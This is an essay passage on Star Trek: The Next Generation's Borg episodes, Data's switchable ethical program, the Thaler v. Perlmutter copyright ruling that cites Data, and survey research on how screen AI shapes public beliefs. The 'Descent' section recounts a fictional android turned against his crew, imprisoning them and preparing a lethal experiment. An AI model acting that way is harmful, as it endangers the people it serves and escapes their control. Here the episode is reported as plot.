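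"Q Who" (May 1989) opens with a new ensign, Sonya Gomez, saying "please" and "thank you" to the machine that makes her hot chocolate. She explains that working with so much artificial intelligence can be dehumanising and that good manners help. Then Q, a nearly all-powerful alien, throws the *Enterprise* seven thousand light years to show Picard that he isn't ready for what is out there. The crew find a planet from which someone has torn every trace of an industrial civilisation. A cube-shaped ship approaches, and a single Borg appears in engineering and examines the equipment, ignoring the people.

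Q tells Picard that the Borg want the ship's technology, not conquest, wealth or power, and calls them "the ultimate user". The Borg cut a section out of the *Enterprise*, killing eighteen people. Aboard the Borg's cube-shaped ship, Riker finds a nursery where babies receive implants soon after birth, and realises that the Borg can link artificial intelligence directly to the brain. The cube repairs itself and chases the *Enterprise*, and Picard escapes only by admitting to Q that he needs help.

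At this stage the Borg raise their own drones, the show's later term for individual Borg, and show no desire to convert anyone else. Memory Alpha notes that they seem to want technology, and that the writers changed their aims in the next story. That change made the Borg much more frightening, because once they wanted to convert people, having no useful technology was no protection.

### Picard becomes a Borg

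In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Borg invade Federation space and ask for Picard by name. They abduct him and tell him that humanity will join them. When he answers that his culture rests on freedom and self-determination, they reply that both are "irrelevant". They reason that human societies follow leaders, so they have chosen him as the human voice to speak for them. Memory Alpha's *The Best of Both Worlds (episode)* quotes them as telling Picard only that "it has been decided", which is chilling partly because nobody takes responsibility for the decision.

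When Picard's crew next see him, machinery covers his face and body. He calls himself Locutus and orders them to surrender. This is assimilation, the Borg's forced conversion of people and technology into parts of the Collective. The first half aired on 18 June 1990 and ended with Riker ordering the crew to fire on the ship that held his captain. Viewers had to wait until the autumn for the second half. The Television Academy's *How Star Trek's First Cliffhanger Made TV History* describes fans wondering all summer whether Picard was dead.

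The weapon fails because the Borg know everything Picard knew about it. They then destroy the fleet Starfleet has gathered to stop them. But the link that gave them Picard's knowledge also gives the crew a way in. Data and Worf, the security chief, take Picard back, and Data connects himself to the Collective through Picard's implants. Picard's own mind breaks through long enough to say "sleep". The Borg protect their weapons and power systems from interference, but not the command that sends drones to rest. Data transmits it, every Borg on the cube shuts down, and the ship destroys itself. DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch says that Data, an android, "pretty much saves the day".

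### Are the Borg artificial intelligence?

The Borg are at least partly artificial. Their brains contain computers, they act as a single mind, and no individual seems to be in charge. If the Collective has thoughts that none of its members would have alone, it may be a mind in its own right, with people serving as some of its hardware. But the series never shows a computer program that built the Borg or gives them orders. Picard's recovery also suggests that the members are still people, though the Collective has silenced them.

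The Borg are best understood as captives whose minds have been absorbed into a single, partly artificial mind. They are people turned into tools, the reverse of Moriarty's story. The crew could easily justify disabling a hostile computer, but destroying the Collective could kill an enormous number of its victims.

Cara Liebowitz, a disability advocate, sees a different fear in the show's treatment of the Borg. In Uncanny Magazine's *Almost Human*, she points out that when Data reports that Picard "has been altered", Worf corrects him in disgust: "He IS a Borg!" Picard has not yet spoken or attacked anyone, so the crew are judging him by his body. The script calls his implants a "hideous mutilation". Wood's comparison with worn-out hips strengthens Liebowitz's case, because it means Wood designed the Borg around something very like ordinary prosthetics.

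Liebowitz probably gives too little weight to what the crew already know. The Borg have abducted Picard, so the crew have reason to fear for more than his appearance, and La Forge's visor frightens no one aboard. Still, the show makes it easy to confuse a machine that restores someone's sight, which they can use as they like, with Borg implants, which take over the person who wears them.

### Hugh and Lore

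In "I, Borg" (1992), the crew rescue an injured young drone. Picard plans to send him back with a program that would spread through the shared link and wipe out the Collective. The plan resembles Data's "sleep" command, but on a larger scale and with permanent effect. Dr Crusher objects that it would be genocide. La Forge befriends the drone, who takes the name Hugh, but Picard coldly tells La Forge to "unattach" himself and compares Hugh to a laboratory animal.

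Even Guinan, whose people the Borg nearly exterminated, comes to doubt the plan. Memory Alpha's *I Borg (episode)* describes how she persuades Picard to meet Hugh before going ahead. Picard pretends to be Locutus and demands that Hugh help assimilate the crew. He expects Hugh to obey, but Hugh refuses in order to protect La Forge, and begins to say "I" instead of "we". Picard gives up the plan and offers Hugh refuge, but Hugh chooses to return to the Borg because he fears they will otherwise come after his friends.

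Picard's test of Hugh, in which he poses as Locutus, is more revealing than the questions he asked Data in court. Hugh had every reason to obey Locutus, and nobody had coached him to refuse. One drone's refusal can't show that every other drone could do the same, but it makes a plan to kill them all very hard to defend. Sparing the Borg also leaves them free to assimilate others. Picard won't use Hugh as a weapon, but he sends him home with his memories intact, hoping that Hugh's new sense of self will spread to other Borg.

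"Descent" (1993) shows the results of Picard's decision to let the Borg survive. An admiral reprimands him for it and orders him to destroy them if he gets another chance. Hugh's individuality had spread to other drones, and the Collective had cut them off. Alone for the first time, they did not know how to live. Lore, Data's murderous twin, took charge of them and promised to make them fully artificial, but his experiments left many dead or damaged. According to TV Tropes, Hugh, who now leads a group resisting Lore, blames the *Enterprise* crew for what happened. He has a point, because the crew gave the drones a self without planning for what came next.

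Lore also gains Data's loyalty by switching off the ethical program that guides Data's behaviour and sending him artificial emotions by a remote signal. Data locks up his friends and prepares an experiment on La Forge's brain that has a 60 per cent chance of killing him. The prisoners improvise a device that restarts the ethical program. Data hesitates, postpones the experiment, and finally refuses Lore's order to kill Picard.

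Grech, Scerri and Zammit conclude in *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* that safeguards like Data's may be vital to human survival. They also say that Lore took away Data's ability to follow Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and require it to obey orders. But Data had never followed those laws. He left Picard and La Forge in danger when he locked the transporter to protect the exocomps. His ethical program seems to help him weigh right and wrong, and doesn't simply put humans first.

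It is still unsettling that someone else can turn off Data's ethical program. Brain injuries can change a person's character too, but an enemy can't normally cause one from a distance and then reverse it. Lore also feeds Data anger while the program is off, which makes it hard to tell how much the missing program matters. Data might have been harmless without his ethics if he hadn't been fed anger, or he might have resisted the anger if his ethics had still been working.

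Data finally shoots Lore and deactivates him, and the crew plan to take him apart for good. Maddox had wanted to take Data apart, but had promised to put him back together. Data had a much better reason to stop Lore, who had killed people and was planning to kill many more. But Lore was no longer a threat once he was switched off, and nobody asks whether he should have a hearing, as Data did.

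## Did the show change how people think about machine minds?

People use *The Next Generation* to talk about machine minds, but it is much harder to show that the series changed what anyone believes about them. A judge, several university teachers, a film director and many bloggers have drawn on it for an example of a machine that might be a person. But someone can bring up Data to explain a view they already held, and a viewer can love the episode about his legal hearing and still think of real computers as appliances.

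### Data in a copyright case

In March 2025 a US appeals court compared Data with ChatGPT. The case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had built a program he named the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register copyright in the picture, listing the program as its only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the work. Thaler sued, lost and appealed.

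The appeals court upheld the refusal. Judge Patricia Millett, who wrote the opinion, spent little time on what the Creativity Machine could do. She looked instead at the Copyright Act of 1976, which never defines "author", to work out what kind of being its rules were written for. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and some of an author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. The Act also refers to authors' signatures, nationality and intentions, whereas it treats machines as tools that somebody owns. Millett accepted that an author might lack any one of these features. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, counted as authors even when the law barred them from owning the copyright in their books. But she concluded that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

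Data appears late in the opinion, where Millett answers Thaler's policy argument that the rule would discourage creative work. She wrote that people who use AI can still seek copyright in what they make with it, and that machines don't respond to economic incentives, though she conceded that future machines might. She noted that science fiction has plenty of such machines and gave the example of Data, who "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry" but has intelligence comparable to a human's. She quoted his ode to his cat from "Schisms" (October 1992) to illustrate his poetry. She added that Congress and the Copyright Office would have time to deal with such machines when they arrived.

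The comparison had almost no effect on the ruling. Millett decided the case on the statute and mentioned Data only to identify a question she didn't have to decide. But under her reading of the Act, an author must be human, however intelligent a machine is, so Data couldn't hold copyright in the poem she quoted unless Congress changed the law. Louvois, the judge at Data's hearing, couldn't leave the problem to a legislature, and Maddox was waiting to take Data apart.

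Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it refused without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place but doesn't endorse it. The justices could still consider human authorship in a later case, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

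### Classrooms, a teddy bear and chatbots

The philosopher Trystan Goetze used the hearing in the last unit of a computer ethics course at Dalhousie University in Canada. In *Should Robots Have Rights?* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, Goetze explains that the clip of Picard questioning Maddox served partly to interest the students and partly to dispose of the question of robot rights before the course turned to problems Goetze considered more pressing, such as racist and sexist machine learning systems and autonomous weapons.

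Goetze taught the clip alongside a paper by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that our treatment of a robot should depend more on whether it is our friend, colleague or family member than on what goes on inside it. Goetze thinks Picard is arguing for the same conclusion when he shows the court Data's medals, a book Picard gave him and the portrait of Tasha Yar. This explains well why the scene works, but it would be a dangerous rule because it would not protect Moriarty, who had no friends aboard the *Enterprise*.

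Syracuse University's School of Information Studies ran a course called "Star Trek and the Information Age". In *The Legal Standing Of "New Life"*, Jones, one of its teaching assistants, used Data's case to introduce machine rights, but expected no court cases about the rights of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "any time soon". Centre College, in Kentucky, has assigned "The Best of Both Worlds", in which the Borg absorb Picard, for a class on the question "Are we already cyborgs?" An episode's place on a syllabus is good evidence that teachers find it useful, but poor evidence of what students believed afterwards.

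In the film *Ted 2* (2015), a foul-mouthed living teddy bear faces the same legal problem as Data and has to prove in court that he is a person, not property. The M0vie Blog (2015) describes the director, Seth MacFarlane, as riffing on "The Measure of a Man", and Ladano (2016), in *TED 2 (2015 Universal)*, reports that MacFarlane acknowledges the debt in the disc commentary. Michael Dorn, who played Worf, also appears as a man dressed as Worf. The episode clearly influenced the film's plot, but the film has little to do with computers, since the bear came to life through a child's wish.

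By 2025 people were applying the episode to the AI systems they used themselves. In *The Measure of a Man — and of a Machine*, Fluckiger (2025) describes rewatching it and being struck by how close the real world had come to it. *We Already Covered This*, by the pseudonymous essayist theposthumanist, goes further and argues that audiences settled the moral question long before chatbots existed. Viewers of Data's hearing, and later of the robot drama *Westworld*, sided with the machines without waiting for proof that they were conscious. The essay takes the praise for both as a moral judgment, and accuses the same viewers of forgetting it when they open ChatGPT.

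Praise for an episode is weak evidence of what viewers thought about AI. They had known Data for a season and a half by the time of the hearing, a human actor played him, and the script made his opponent unpleasant. Viewers may also have just enjoyed a good courtroom drama. If theposthumanist is right that fans of these stories ignore the lesson once they meet real AI, the show persuaded them about Data but not about machines in general.

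Specialists also use Data as shorthand. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2024), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed experts about the stories people tell about AI. One expert gave Data as the example of "the Pinocchio story", which they called one of the two main narratives in Hollywood and science fiction. The interviewees were mostly tired of such familiar stories, which they thought distracted the public from what the technology could actually do.

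People can refer to a story without believing it. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction's influence, describes a British study by Hughes and Kitzinger. They ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about new technologies such as stem cell research and genetically modified crops. People often mentioned science fiction, but many did so as a joke, as a criticism or to illustrate an opinion quickly.

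### Does AI on screen change beliefs?

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, studied whether films, television and games shape what Americans believe about AI. They began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from films including *Terminator 2* and *Her*, a romance between a man and his computer's operating system. The researchers used these discussions to write a survey, which 1,222 people in the United States answered in spring 2020. Quotas kept the sample close to the census for age, education and gender.

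Most respondents did not expect real AI to behave like AI in films. When asked to tick everything AI can do, 624 chose replacing human jobs, 228 taking over the world, and only 87 feeling emotion. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover, which suggests that viewers don't simply absorb whatever they watch.

Nader and colleagues did find differences between people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. They printed the number of people behind each result, leaving out neutral answers, and those numbers give the following percentages:

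| Belief about real AI | Among those who find screen AI realistic | Among those who find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The gap on relationships is large, but smaller than the paper makes it sound. Nader and colleagues write that people who find screen AI realistic are "nearly 4 times more likely" to see themselves in such a relationship. That figure is the ratio of the two groups' odds, where odds are the number who said yes divided by the number who said no. The percentages who said yes differ by a factor of a little under three.

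The result about robots taking over the world is much shakier. Nader and colleagues report a p-value of .005, meaning that if the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a gap this big only about once in 200 surveys. They say they used chi-square tests, a standard way of comparing counts, but running that test on the counts they printed gives a p-value of about .19, or roughly one in five. Either a count or the p-value is probably wrong. As published, the numbers don't support the paper's claim that people who trust screen AI are more likely to expect apocalyptic robots.

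Even the result on relationships doesn't show that fiction changed anyone's mind. Someone who can already imagine loving a machine will probably find *Her* more believable. Men, younger people and city dwellers were also more likely to imagine such a relationship, and the comparison didn't adjust for those differences.

The survey provides even less evidence about a single series. The question behind the table covered entertainment in general, and *Star Trek* appeared elsewhere in the survey only as a franchise spanning more than fifty years of series and films. About 37 per cent of respondents called its portrayal of AI realistic and 47 per cent unrealistic. Half said the portrayal was a mixture of positive and negative, while 31 per cent thought it positive and 7 per cent negative. They might have been thinking of Data, the ship's computer, or a character from another *Star Trek* series.

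The date also matters because in spring 2020 ChatGPT was still more than two years away, and many people had little besides films and voice assistants to base their ideas on. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* reports that when American focus groups discussed deepfakes after ChatGPT's release, it was the example of AI that stood out most. "It's everywhere today," one participant said. Direct experience may well weaken whatever influence fiction had. Pintér describes a 2013 study in which people who met a real robot adjusted the hopes and fears they had picked up from science fiction to fit the robot they met.

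### Where the evidence stands

Pintér reviewed English-language research published up to 2025 and concluded that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI, but that its effect on their attitudes depends heavily on context. In a 2015 survey of 1,541 American adults, Liang and Lee found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, after allowing for demographic differences. But Brewer and colleagues later found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among those who often talked about technology.

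The closest evidence about *Star Trek* comes from Young and Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Viewers of frightening franchises such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose these weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This could mean that *Star Trek* puts people at ease with intelligent machines, or that people who already worry about killer robots may be drawn to films about them. The first explanation also fits poorly with *The Next Generation* episode "The Arsenal of Freedom", in which an automated weapon has wiped out its own makers.

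There is another reason to be careful with claims that fiction shapes opinion. Kitzinger, whose work Pintér also discusses, interviewed scientists and policymakers and argued that science fiction gives them an alibi, because they can blame films for public fear of a technology and avoid discussing whether the fear is reasonable.

Pintér found few experiments that directly measured the effect of science fiction and no long-term studies of viewers. More recent American surveys have not supplied this evidence. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans viewed AI science more negatively than science in general, and that their views of it did not improve between 2024 and 2025. The paper left open whether media exposure causes such views.

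*Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from social robots, asked participants which of 16 named films and series they had seen and how well they remembered them. Researchers could better study the effect of one series by showing Data's hearing to people who had never seen it and a different drama to a comparison group. They could ask both groups about AI beforehand, straight afterwards and a year later. Until someone does this, the claim that *The Next Generation* changed beliefs about machine minds is plausible but unproven.

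### Data and the AI of 2026

If viewers did take their idea of a machine mind from Data, they were badly prepared for the order in which real AI gained its abilities. Data reasons superbly from the first episode, but he speaks stiffly and his poems are lifeless. Real systems learned to write fluently while still making elementary reasoning mistakes. Writing in March 2025, Millett thought ChatGPT might be the better poet and Data much the better mind. AI has become far better at reasoning since then, so her remark about poetry is now more accurate than the one about intelligence.

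The difference matters because stiffness is one of the main ways people in the show can tell that Data is a machine, and users of a modern chatbot don't have that clue. In this respect the holodeck was a better forecast than Data. Its characters talk fluently, as a chatbot does when a user asks it to play a part. The chatbot's users have the same doubt Picard had about the simulated policeman and his worries.
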